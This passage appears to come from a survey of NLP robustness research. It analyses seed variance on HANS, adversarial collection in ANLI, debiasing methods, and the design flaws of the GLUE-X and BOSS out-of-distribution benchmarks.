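McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, then fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained parameters and used the same training examples. They differed only in the random initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. The HANS rows below cover only pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer:

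| Test | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 | below 0.5 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| HANS, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| HANS, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |
| Subject and object swapped (part of lexical overlap) | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |

On MultiNLI, pairs of runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. A developer could not have told from the runs' MultiNLI scores which ones could distinguish "the doctor visited the lawyer" from "the lawyer visited the doctor". *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on these runs, which found that the ones that did well on lexical overlap and the ones that failed ended up in separate low-loss regions of parameter space. Both regions fit MultiNLI about equally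 well, so small random differences can determine which one a run ends up in.

This makes comparisons based on one run nearly useless for the lexical overlap pairs. If two training methods are equally good and each has a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of 12 × √2 ≈ 17 points. If scores are roughly normally distributed, one method will score more than 17 points above the other in about a third of such comparisons. Averaging five runs of each method reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 7.6 points. Reducing it to 2.5 points, so that a true difference of 5 points equals two standard deviations, takes about 46 runs of each.

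The original HANS result calls for the same caution. BERT's 16% on lexical overlap is one standard deviation below the mean of the hundred runs. The conclusion still holds, since even the best run was only slightly above chance, but the exact figure means little. Run-to-run variation matters much less on the other two heuristics, where all hundred runs performed poorly.

### ANLI and selection against a model

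Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected a test set for *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI) by asking people to fool a model. A crowd worker received a passage of several sentences and a target label, then wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label. A model immediately classified the pair, and the worker saw its probabilities. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model was wrong, other people checked the label, and the pair counted only if at least two of them agreed with the writer.

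The first of three rounds used a BERT-Large model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI as the target model. The second and third used groups of RoBERTa models also trained on data from earlier rounds. The first two rounds took their passages from Wikipedia, and the third added news, fiction, speech and instructions. The test sets contain only verified model errors, so the BERT-Large model scores zero on the first round by design. FEVER, in the table below, is a fact-checking dataset converted to NLI.

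| Model and training data | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | MultiNLI matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MultiNLI (opponent in round 1) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa: the same, FEVER and round 1 (opponent in round 2) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa: all of these and round 2 (opponent in round 3) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 91.0 |
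| RoBERTa: all data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| XLNet: all data | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |

Several of these scores are below chance (33%), but they are not the accuracy to expect on unfamiliar text. In round 2, the model's label matched the writer's on about 83% of the hypotheses, even though people were writing them to trick it. Only 8% of the hypotheses became verified errors, and the test set consists entirely of such errors. RoBERTa's 19.3% on that test set mostly reflects this selection.

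The choice of opponent also affects how models rank. When both are trained on all the data, RoBERTa beats XLNet by 6.2 points in round 1, where the opponent was BERT, but scores lower than XLNet in rounds 2 and 3, where the opponent was RoBERTa. XLNet may be slightly better on those texts, or RoBERTa may score lower because the items were selected for fooling it. This selection also affects related models. BERT scored below chance in rounds 2 and 3, even though those items were selected for fooling RoBERTa.

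Over all three ANLI rounds, RoBERTa scored 31.1% when trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, and 53.7% when FEVER and ANLI training data were added. The source drop from MultiNLI is 90.8 − 31.1 = 59.7 points. A rough estimate of the target drop is 53.7 − 31.1 = 22.6 points, the part of the loss recovered by adding that data. The remaining 37 points come from test items that are hard even for a model trained on ANLI.

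### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to remove the artefacts from the data, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that filtering can create new ones. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. They suggest balancing clues across labels instead.

To create counterfactual data, an annotator makes the smallest change to a sentence that changes the label, so most of the words then occur with both labels. Every edited pair requires human work, and the method balances only the clues that the edits happen to cover. Collecting cleaner data from the start also takes a lot of work, as *HypoNLI* (2020) points out. In ANLI, writers took about 200 seconds on average to produce each verified model error in round 1 and 355 seconds in round 2.

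McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen generated 30,000 new sentence pairs from HANS's syntactic templates and added them to MultiNLI's training set, increasing its size by about 8%. After training on the combined set, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. Two of the three older models became less accurate on MultiNLI, with one falling from 72.4% to 66.0% and the other from 67.0% to 63.9%.

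BERT might have learned the templates, so they also trained it with some templates left out. It handled unseen sentences beginning with "probably" or "certainly" well. But when they left out the entailed passive pairs, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", it got them all wrong, though it had got them all right before the extra training. The training data still contained many non-entailed passive pairs, so BERT had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis. On a separate dataset of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

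Other methods leave the data alone and change the training. In a product of experts, a hypothesis-only model and the main model make a joint prediction during training:

joint(label) ∝ main(label | premise, hypothesis) × biased(label | hypothesis)

Suppose the hypothesis contains "nobody", the correct label is contradiction, and the biased model gives that label a probability of 0.84. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the joint prediction for contradiction is also 0.84. The loss is then −ln 0.84 ≈ 0.17, compared with ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for the main model alone. The main model therefore learns little from this pair and more from pairs where the biased model is wrong. After training, developers discard the biased model.

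*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) describes an adversarial version. A second classifier tries to predict the label from the network's representation of the hypothesis, and reversed gradients train the network to make that prediction harder.

The measured benefits of debiasing are small. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), removing the method lowered SNLI accuracy by 0.20 points, which is less than the sampling error of a 10,000-item test. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compiled earlier results for models trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI. The adversarial method raised an LSTM's accuracy by 1.4 points, to 47.2%, while a product of experts lowered BERT's by 0.8 points, to 73.6%. Changing the base model had a much larger effect, since RoBERTa-large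 scored 85.8% without debiasing.

MultiNLI is not an ideal test of these methods, however, because words like "no" and "never" also predict contradiction there. A model that stops using them loses a useful clue. Stacey and colleagues also cite evidence that training against one bias can make a model rely more on others.

### Newer language models

Stacey and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning newer models on SNLI helps or harms them on other NLI data. They evaluated GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash when prompted with a few examples, and again after fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI pairs. The test sets fall into a harder group, which includes all three ANLI rounds, and an easier group, which includes both MultiNLI tests.

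| Model | SNLI (%) | Six harder test sets (%) | Five easier test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

The difficulty of the test data cannot explain the 11 points that Gemini lost on the harder sets, because the test data stays the same. A test set counted as harder if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. This rule is slightly unfair to GPT-4o-mini because it could exaggerate that model's loss, but it could not exaggerate Gemini's larger loss. Fine-tuning may have taught both models the conventions of short captions, where most inferences are simple.

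Choosing the training examples more carefully recovered only part of the loss. When Stacey and colleagues replaced some of the 10,000 pairs with ones that GPT-4o-mini was unsure about, the model's average score on the harder sets rose by 1.45 points to 61.1%, still below its score without fine-tuning. The gain was statistically significant with 20 runs but not with five. A manual check found labelling errors in 24% of the selected pairs, compared with 4% of ordinary SNLI data.

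Short synthetic pairs written by GPT-4o-mini raised the model's own average by 3.7 points on the easier sets and lowered it by 0.8 points on the harder ones. Such pairs can also have artefacts of their own. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one language model's pairs did much better on other language models' pairs than on SNLI.

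ANLI still distinguishes between models that score the same on SNLI. RoBERTa-large, trained on all of SNLI, and the fine-tuned Gemini both scored 92.6% on SNLI, but on ANLI's third round RoBERTa-large scored 28.3% and Gemini scored 61.5%. RoBERTa is at a disadvantage in that round because annotators wrote the examples to fool RoBERTa models. In the first round, where annotators were trying to fool BERT, the gap was still about 30 points (42.9% and 72.7%).

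In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), GPT-4o averaged 71.4% over the three rounds of ANLI, Mistral Large 3 63.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 57.7%. A RoBERTa-large model trained on ANLI scored 56.1%. The three language models were closer together on MultiNLI, at 81.5%, 80.7% and 74.2%, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scored higher than all three, at 87.8%.

The same study removed all the nouns from the test pairs, which should make most of them impossible to judge. On MultiNLI, the fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy and GPT-4o kept 56%, so the remaining words still helped both models a lot. On ANLI, all four models kept only 23% to 26%. ANLI's items therefore seem to offer fewer clues outside the nouns, which is a better reason to use it than its low scores.

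The evidence on HANS is weaker. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them on seven other datasets, using two labels throughout. HANS scores ranged from 51% to 67%, where chance is 50%. The largest OLMo2 model, with 32 billion parameters, did best. After training on MultiNLI, however, it led the largest OPT model by only 2.2 points, with standard deviations of 6 to 7 points over three runs. The same two models differed more clearly on ANLI, scoring 68.3% and 53.0%.

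Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether doing well on one OOD dataset predicts doing well on another. At many points during training, they calculated how far a model's score on each dataset was above or below what its ID score would predict, then correlated these differences between datasets. Some pairs of datasets correlated positively for one model and negatively for another, so a good HANS score does not guarantee a good ANLI score, or the reverse.

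These HANS results come from small training sets and models well behind current ones, so they don't show whether HANS still separates the strongest systems. Overall accuracy would also be the wrong figure to compare, because a model that answers "entailment" to every pair and one that guesses at random both score 50%, though only the first has the weakness HANS was built to find.

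## GLUE-X: testing GLUE models on data from other sources

While the NLI experiments above each cover one task, GLUE-X applies the same procedure to eight. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the training data of GLUE, a popular collection of English language tasks, and tested them on similar datasets from other sources. OOD scores were about 20% lower than ID scores on average. But almost a third of the best model's drop in score comes from a single task, whose test labels may not mean the same thing as its training labels.

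### How models passed GLUE's human baseline

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) has nine tasks, and a model's GLUE score is its average score across them. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues justified the benchmark partly by pointing out that most models at the time struggled with out-of-domain data. But most of GLUE's test sets come from the same sources as its training sets.

The best GLUE score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019, when *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated human performance at 87.1. By the time GLUE-X appeared, more than 20 single models on the leaderboard had beaten the human baseline.

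Some of the models' advantage over people came from training on many more examples from the datasets. Nangia and Bowman's crowd workers saw short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and the majority vote of five workers counted as the human answer. On QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same, people scored 80.4% and BERT-Large scored 89.3%. BERT had 364,000 training examples, and Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels. When they trained BERT on only 500 examples, it scored 75.4%, below the crowd workers. Learning QQP's labelling conventions should help a model much less on paraphrases from another source.

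*SuperGLUE* (2019) responded to the rising scores with harder tasks. GLUE-X keeps the old tasks and changes the test data.

### Eight tasks and their test sets

Yang and colleagues dropped one GLUE task, WNLI, because it has too little data. They paired the other eight as follows:

| Task | GLUE training data | OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart |
| Grammatical acceptability | CoLA | Grammar Test |
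| Sentence similarity | STS-B | SICK |
| NLI, three labels | MultiNLI | MultiNLI mismatched, SNLI, SICK |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | QNLI | NewsQA |
| NLI, two labels | RTE | SciTail, HANS |
| Paraphrase | MRPC | QQP, Twitter |
| Paraphrase | QQP | MRPC, Twitter |

GLUE-X reports 15 out-of-distribution datasets, but its table has only 14 different names. The total is 15 if SICK counts twice, since one task uses its similarity scores and another its inference labels. Most of the datasets already existed, but Grammar Test is new, and NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, had to be converted to QNLI's format.

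### Where the best model loses its points

The main measure is the source drop as a share of the ID score. ELECTRA-large, the best of the fine-tuned models, averaged 89.18 on GLUE and 74.62 on the OOD sets:

relative loss = (89.18 − 74.62) / 89.18 = 16.33%

The average performance loss across all 19 fine-tuned models was 20.05%. The 21 models in the paper's abstract include GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which Yang and colleagues prompted rather than fine-tuned. The in-distribution (ID) scores come from GLUE's validation sets, and Yang and colleagues also chose each model's settings and checkpoint by ID performance. If they used the same validation data to make those choices, the ID scores are slightly too high and the losses slightly exaggerated.

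ELECTRA-large's loss varied enormously between tasks:

| Training data | ID | OOD | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.25 | 94.67 | 2.58 |
| STS-B | 88.06 | 81.14 | 6.92 |
| RTE | 88.45 | 78.74 | 9.71 |
| MultiNLI | 89.29 | 76.94 | 12.35 |
| QQP | 89.84 | 77.24 | 12.60 |
| QNLI | 93.65 | 80.44 | 13.21 |
| MRPC | 92.60 | 69.96 | 22.64 |
| CoLA | 74.33 | 37.85 | 36.48 |

CoLA accounts for 31% of the total. Its scores are Matthews correlations, where 0 means chance, so 37.85 should not be averaged with accuracies. Without CoLA, the relative loss falls from 16.3% to 12.5%, and ELECTRA-large's lead over T5-large, the second-best model, shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.4.

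Yang and colleagues explain the CoLA result by saying that its test set differs most from the training data. Their own distance measurements don't support this. They used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar texts are within and between two datasets:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are features of texts from one dataset, y and y′ are features of texts from the other, and k measures the similarity of two texts. Identical distributions have a distance of zero. CoLA models lost the most performance of any task, but the distance from CoLA to Grammar Test was 0.23, one of the smallest. Sentiment classifiers lost very little, although the distances from SST-2 to its four test sets were between 1.1 and 2.4. These distances are poor evidence that larger shifts cause larger losses on GLUE-X, though they may not be strictly comparable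 between tasks.

A change in labelling rules seems a likely cause of the CoLA loss, and a distance between texts cannot detect such a change. Yang and colleagues made Grammar Test from 304,277 high-school English exam items, filling the blanks with right answers for acceptable sentences and wrong answers for unacceptable ones. A wrong answer may produce a grammatical sentence with the wrong meaning. One of their acceptable examples contains "the company, In other words", with a stray capital letter and arguably a comma in place of a full stop. But changed rules probably aren't the whole explanation, because human annotators reached a correlation of 58.98 on the same test.

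### Model family, size and tuning

Yang and colleagues conclude that the type of model affects OOD robustness more than its size does. They point to T5, whose three sizes have similar relative losses even though the largest has twelve times as many parameters as the smallest. The relative losses below, in percent, give their claim only partial support:

| Family | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
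| ELECTRA | 20.17 | 21.11 | 16.33 |
| T5 | 18.57 | 18.47 | 16.98 |
| RoBERTa | – | 19.40 | 18.46 |
| BART | – | 20.65 | 19.15 |
| XLNet | – | 21.50 | 19.67 |
| BERT | – | 21.91 | 20.97 |

The large version of a model usually loses one to two points less than the base version, a smaller difference than that between model families. For ELECTRA, the reduction is 4.8 points, about as much as the whole spread between the large models. The large version also has the higher OOD score in every family. A model can have a low relative loss without a high OOD score. T5-small ranks fifth of 19 by relative loss but only twelfth by OOD score, because its ID score is low too.

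The families also differ in their pretraining. BERT and RoBERTa have nearly the same architecture, so their different losses probably come from how their developers trained them. T5's developers also trained it on labelled datasets, which *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) excludes from its own OOD tests to avoid contamination. Those datasets very likely included QQP, one of the two test sets for models trained on MRPC. The three T5 models took the top three places on that task, including T5-small, which has 61 million parameters.

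The tuning experiment is much smaller and uses only one model (RoBERTa-base) and one task (MultiNLI). Yang and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the output layer, and with linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), which trains the output layer first and then the whole model.

LP-FT is meant to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. Boglioni and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning with a randomly initialised output layer can distort a model's features, which makes the model generalise worse. In the GLUE-X experiment, LP-FT did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on OOD data, and linear probing did badly on both ID and OOD data. This is weak evidence for LP-FT because Yang and colleagues show the scores only in a bar chart and report no repeated runs.

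### Whether models use the same words as people

A classifier could do well on a new dataset for the wrong reasons. To check for this, Yang and colleagues asked annotators to mark the words that justified the label in 6,000 reviews each from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon. They then removed short phrases from the model's input and measured how much its score for the correct label changed. They treated phrases that changed the score a lot as the model's rationale.

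Overlap with the human rationales was low for every model. F1 scores ranged from 11.45 for RoBERTa-large to 20.54 for ELECTRA-small, while the annotators' agreement with each other was between 84 and 87 on the same scale. RoBERTa-large scored lowest even though it was more accurate than ELECTRA-small on the OOD sentiment data (93.07% against 89.40%). On explanations for SNLI pairs, it ranked second of the 19 models, with an F1 of 34.89. Yang and colleagues treat overlap as a sign of how far a model can be trusted, but it is weak evidence of general robustness because RoBERTa-large ranked last on one task and second on the other.

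### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

An appendix reports results for two prompted models, text-davinci-003 ("GPT-3") and gpt-3.5-turbo ("GPT-3.5"), on 1,000 items per task. The prompt contained one GLUE example for each label. GPT-3 averaged 76.49 on GLUE and 64.98 on the OOD sets, and GPT-3.5 averaged 78.39 and 66.90.

The paper lists losses of 11.51 and 11.49 for the GPT models and 16.33 for ELECTRA-large. The GPT losses are in points and ELECTRA-large's is a percentage, which makes the GPT models look considerably more robust than they are. Their percentage losses are 15.0% and 14.7%.

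Both GPT models lost more than 11 points, even though a few examples in a prompt can't teach a model much about the quirks of a dataset. Most of that loss probably comes from harder test data, different labelling rules or GLUE items in the models' pretraining data. The first two would also lower the OOD scores of fine-tuned models such as ELECTRA. The size of GPT-3.5's loss relative to ELECTRA's varies by task. GPT-3.5 lost 6.2 points on MultiNLI's test sets, about half of ELECTRA's loss, but 15.5 on the similarity task, more than twice ELECTRA's. Yang and colleagues advise caution because they don't know whether the GPT models' training data included the test sets.

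### The human baseline

Yang and colleagues had annotators label 1,000 items from each out-of-distribution dataset after seeing only a few GLUE examples. Ten people labelled each SICK item, and two labelled each item from the other datasets. Every annotator had a degree in English or a PhD from an English-speaking country.

The human average in the results tables is 80.14, 5.5 points above ELECTRA-large. The introduction to Yang and colleagues' preprint gives 81.3, the average of an older set of scores that remains in the appendix. The tables are the better source, and the introduction to the published version also gives 80.14. But according to a footnote in both versions, the human scores for RTE, MRPC and QQP are still being adjusted. The adjustments can be large, as with QQP, whose score fell from 85.43 in the older set to 78.46 in the newer one.

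Those three tasks and CoLA account for almost 90% of the human lead. On the remaining four tasks, people averaged 84.5 and ELECTRA-large 83.3. The conclusion that models are far behind people therefore depends mostly on provisional scores and on the exam questions.

The estimate that people lose only 7.82% under shift is even less reliable. It uses Nangia and Bowman's 87.1 as the human ID score, which includes the WNLI task that GLUE-X leaves out. Without WNLI, their average is 85.9, and the loss falls to 6.7%. The ID and OOD scores also come from different people, with five votes per ID item and usually two per OOD item. On QQP, people did better out of distribution, averaging 70.0 on QQP itself (the mean of accuracy and F1) and 78.46 on its OOD sets, presumably because QQP's own labels are so hard to explain.

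### Test sets chosen by availability

Yang and colleagues chose popular datasets for testing but did not require them to differ from the training data by any minimum amount, so some training and test sets are similar. SST-2 and IMDb both consist of film reviews, and models had already shown almost no drop in performance on MultiNLI's mismatched genres. The BOSS paper later criticised this way of choosing test sets.

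Yang and colleagues distinguish GLUE-X from challenge sets such as ANLI, but they include HANS, whose sentences are generated from templates to make models that rely on word overlap fail. The published RTE score combines HANS with SciTail, a set of naturally occurring sentences about science, so a low score could come from reliance on word overlap, trouble with science, or both. Stacey and colleagues avoid this by reporting results on challenge sets and ordinary OOD sets separately.

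Averages also hide differences between test sets whose scores people might expect to rise and fall together. In Boglioni and colleagues' experiments, the largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MultiNLI but about chance (49.7%) on PAWS, a set of tricky paraphrases.

Yang and colleagues also had to convert some labels. For the similarity task, they rounded SICK's continuous scores to five whole numbers, so two pairs with almost the same similarity can end up in different classes. GLUE-X also doesn't measure target drop. MRPC and QQP serve as test sets for each other, which would be enough to calculate target drop in both directions, but the published scores combine each of these results with the result on Twitter.

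### Use in 2025 and 2026

Yang and colleagues promised to maintain GLUE-X and set up a public leaderboard, but there is little sign of recent activity. Their code repository had 93 stars and two forks in June 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone still updates the leaderboard.

Researchers have recently tended to choose their own pairs of training and test datasets instead of running the whole suite. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) trains on MultiNLI and tests on HANS and SNLI, and for sentiment it tests on tweets and financial news as well as Yelp. *SOI Matters* (2025) reverses one GLUE-X pair by training on SciTail and testing on RTE. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) pairs SST-2 with IMDb and MRPC with QQP, as GLUE-X does. It also pairs RTE with QNLI, which changes the task as well as the text. Scores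 from these studies are not comparable with GLUE-X averages, even where the datasets overlap.

The original GLUE has remained in wider use than GLUE-X, although *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls it a cautionary tale in which rising scores hid models' reliance on brittle shortcuts. *NeoBERT* (2025), which presents a newer BERT-type model, acknowledges GLUE's known limitations but still reports a score of 89.0 to allow comparison with the many earlier models tested on it.

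## BOSS: choosing test sets that are far from the training data

Yuan and colleagues built the benchmark suite BOSS because they considered earlier tests of distribution shift, including those in GLUE-X, too easy. They listed the datasets used in 25 earlier studies. For sentiment analysis, most of these studies trained a classifier on one collection of reviews and tested it on another. Two review collections may be too similar for this to be much of a shift, and a test on which every model does well can't distinguish robust models from fragile ones.

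BOSS has five tasks, each with one training set and three OOD test sets. The drops are larger, with an average source drop of 34 points for ordinary fine-tuning, but the change of source is only one of several causes. Some of the others come from how Yuan and colleagues chose and prepared the data.

### Similarity between datasets

For each task, Yuan and colleagues collected candidate datasets and narrowed them down by three rules:

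1. The training set should be large and diverse, so that a model can learn the task from it.
2. Each test set should come from a different text source, and its texts should have low similarity to the training set.
3. Among the remaining candidates, those that cause the largest drop in performance take priority.

They measured similarity with SimCSE, a neural network that converts a text into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The average of all the vectors in a dataset is its centroid. The similarity of datasets A and B is the cosine of the angle between their centroids, multiplied by 100:

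c_A = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)

similarity(A, B) = 100 · (c_A · c_B) / (‖c_A‖ ‖c_B‖)

Here f(xᵢ) is the vector for text i, and n is the number of texts in A. Two centroids that point in the same direction score 100, and two at right angles score 0. IMDb and SST, which both contain film reviews, score 84.6. Amazon reviews and SemEval, a collection of tweets, score 24.7.

Comparing centroids ignores how varied the texts are. Like the distances in GLUE-X, it also cannot detect a change in labelling rules.

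### The sentiment test sets

Yuan and colleagues started with seven sentiment datasets and chose Amazon for training. It covers 29 product categories, and they sampled 30,000 training reviews from it, with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative ones. They then fine-tuned a T5 model on these reviews and tested it on the candidates:

| Test set | Type of text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
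| Amazon | Product reviews | 90.9 |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 92.7 |
| SST | Film reviews | 75.2 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 49.9 |
| DynaSent | Sentences, some written to fool a model | 47.4 |

The other two candidates, DSC and Yelp, contain product reviews like Amazon's, so the source rule excludes them. The rule also allows only one of the two film review sets, IMDb and SST. SST is the more challenging choice because the model scored higher on IMDb than on Amazon itself. SemEval and DynaSent each have their own source, and the model's score drops by more than 40 points on both. The three test sets are therefore SST, SemEval and DynaSent.

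Part of the difference between IMDb and SST may come from their labels. IMDb has only positive and negative reviews, whereas the SST test also includes neutral ones, which are easy to confuse with the other two. Yuan and colleagues also deleted borderline reviews from Amazon (those with two or four stars) and SST (those in the equivalent bands), but not from SemEval, so mildly positive tweets presumably remain there. The deletions make the Amazon test easier, which increases the source drop from Amazon to SemEval.

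The model's size is also unclear. The June 2023 preprint attributes the same scores to T5-large when choosing datasets and to T5-base when comparing training methods.

### All five tasks

Two of BOSS's tasks do not assign a label to a whole text. In named entity recognition, a model marks the names in a sentence and gives each a type, such as person or organisation. In extractive question answering, it marks the words in a passage that answer a question. Scores for these two tasks are F1 scores, and the rest are accuracies:

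| Task | Training set (ID score) | Test sets (OOD score) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (90.9) | DynaSent (47.4), SemEval (49.9), SST (75.2) |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments (87.2) | AdvCivil (57.5), Implicit Hate (63.8), ToxiGen (68.8) |
| NLI | MultiNLI (89.4) | ANLI (36.2), ContractNLI (37.1), WANLI (63.3) |
| Named entities | Few-NERD (79.9) | CoNLL (69.1), E-NER (48.0), WNUT (45.5) |
| Question answering | SQuAD (93.1) | AdvQA (51.2), NewsQA (63.8), SearchQA (37.5) |

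The sources include legal contracts (ContractNLI), news (CoNLL and NewsQA) and social media (Implicit Hate and most of WNUT).

### Exceptions to the similarity rule

For three of its five tasks, BOSS includes the candidate that is most similar to the training set (AdvCivil, WANLI and AdvQA). Later descriptions make the selection sound more mechanical than it was. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Quantized LLMs*, write that BOSS uses the pairs of datasets with the lowest similarity. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) says it uses SimCSE to construct maximally challenging splits.

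The table below compares one included and one excluded candidate for each of four tasks:

| Training set | Candidate | Similarity | Score | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | IMDb | 36.7 | 92.7 | No |
| Amazon | DynaSent | 57.3 | 47.4 | Yes |
| Civil Comments | Hate Speech | 66.9 | 80.4 | No |
| Civil Comments | AdvCivil | 95.2 | 57.5 | Yes |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 47.4 | 87.3 | No |
| MultiNLI | WANLI | 85.2 | 63.3 | Yes |
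| SQuAD | SQuAD Shifts | 42.8 | 89.0 | No |
| SQuAD | AdvQA | 96.3 | 51.2 | Yes |

In each of these comparisons, the model did worse on the dataset that is more similar to its training data. Some datasets are both distant and difficult, such as ContractNLI, which has a similarity of 3.6 to MultiNLI. But SQuAD Shifts is the most distant of the question-answering candidates and also the easiest. SimCSE similarity therefore predicts performance loss poorly, as did the distances in GLUE-X.

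Yuan and colleagues justify the exceptions by noting that these three datasets derive from the training sets, so some similarity is expected. They also wanted an adversarial test set for each task where possible. They calculated similarity from the passages alone for question answering and from the premises alone for NLI. AdvQA consists of new questions, written to fool models, about SQuAD's passages, so its score of 96.3 reflects the shared passages but not the new questions.

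BOSS therefore often selects datasets by how much performance drops on them. As with WILDS, this makes the average drop a poor estimate of the usual loss in performance. Calderon and colleagues also warn that large source drops on challenge sets may mainly reflect harder data.

### Adversarial text, machine-written text and new labelling rules

BOSS averages results over test sets that measure different things. DynaSent (in part), AdvCivil, ANLI and AdvQA are adversarial. ToxiGen is machine-generated, and people and a language model created WANLI together. The average drop from the source dataset is 42 points on the four adversarial sets, 22 on the two with machine-written text and 33 on the other nine. The adversarial sets increase the overall average drop, but it would still be large without them.

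AdvCivil is an especially odd test of a new source, because its texts come from Civil Comments. Yuan and colleagues added typos and distracting sentences to existing comments, then had three annotators remove any that no longer fitted their label or made sense. A low score is evidence that a model handles these edits badly, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle comments from another website.

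The nine remaining sets have other complications. Few-NERD has eight entity types, including "art", "building" and "event", while CoNLL has only four. A model trained on Few-NERD may label a book title as art, which would be wrong on CoNLL because it has no such category. In toxicity detection, Implicit Hate's labels indicate whether a tweet is hateful, so they, like HateXplain's, follow a different rule from those of Civil Comments.

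NLI has a similar problem with its neutral category. Boglioni and colleagues removed all neutral examples from their NLI experiments because datasets follow different annotation policies, but BOSS keeps them. ContractNLI's premises also average about 1,700 words, compared with 19 in MultiNLI's test set. If the model's input limit cut off the relevant clause, the low score would partly reflect that limit.

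### How OOD scores change as ID scores rise

Yuan and colleagues tested whether improving a model on familiar data also improves it on other data. They trained T5 and DeBERTa (a relative of BERT) models of different sizes, varying the number of training steps, training examples and trainable parameters. They then plotted each model's ID score against its OOD score and fitted lines to the points. They found three common patterns and one exception.

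For named entities, sentiment, and toxicity on Implicit Hate and ToxiGen, OOD scores rise roughly in a straight line with ID scores, which Yuan and colleagues compare to earlier results from image classification. The slope is usually less than one, so the gap between the two scores widens as ID scores rise. The sentiment graphs contain two straight lines, a shallow one mostly for T5-small and a steeper one for larger models that starts at an ID accuracy of about 85%, but Yuan and colleagues still group them with the other linear cases.

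In question answering, OOD scores rise slowly with ID scores at first, then much faster once the ID score passes a turning point. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts that work only on SQuAD and later learn more general knowledge of the task. They cite earlier work but don't measure how much their models rely on shortcuts before and after the turning point. A harder test set could also produce this pattern without any shortcuts, because if most SearchQA questions require skills that a model learns late in training, its score will stay low until then.

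From MultiNLI to ANLI, OOD accuracy first falls as ID accuracy rises, then recovers, forming a V. Yuan and colleagues compare this to a U-shaped pattern in larger language models, where medium-sized models become good at a "distractor task" before the largest learn to ignore it. Here the distractor would be detecting word overlap or another spurious clue. This explanation is plausible given BERT's results on HANS, but they did not measure reliance on word overlap on both sides of the turning point, which would be needed to test it.

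One reason to be cautious about the V is that ANLI accuracy varies only between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. With 3,200 test items, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Because ANLI selects examples that earlier models got wrong, learning from MultiNLI could also push a new model below chance, even if word overlap is not the cause.

The V for ContractNLI may have another cause. Two prompted models, T0-3B and T5-3B, both scored 46.29% there, which suggests that each gave a single answer to every item. A barely trained model could start near this score and get worse as it begins to vary its answers. The fully fine-tuned T5 scored lower, at 37.1%.

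### The falling line from Civil Comments to AdvCivil

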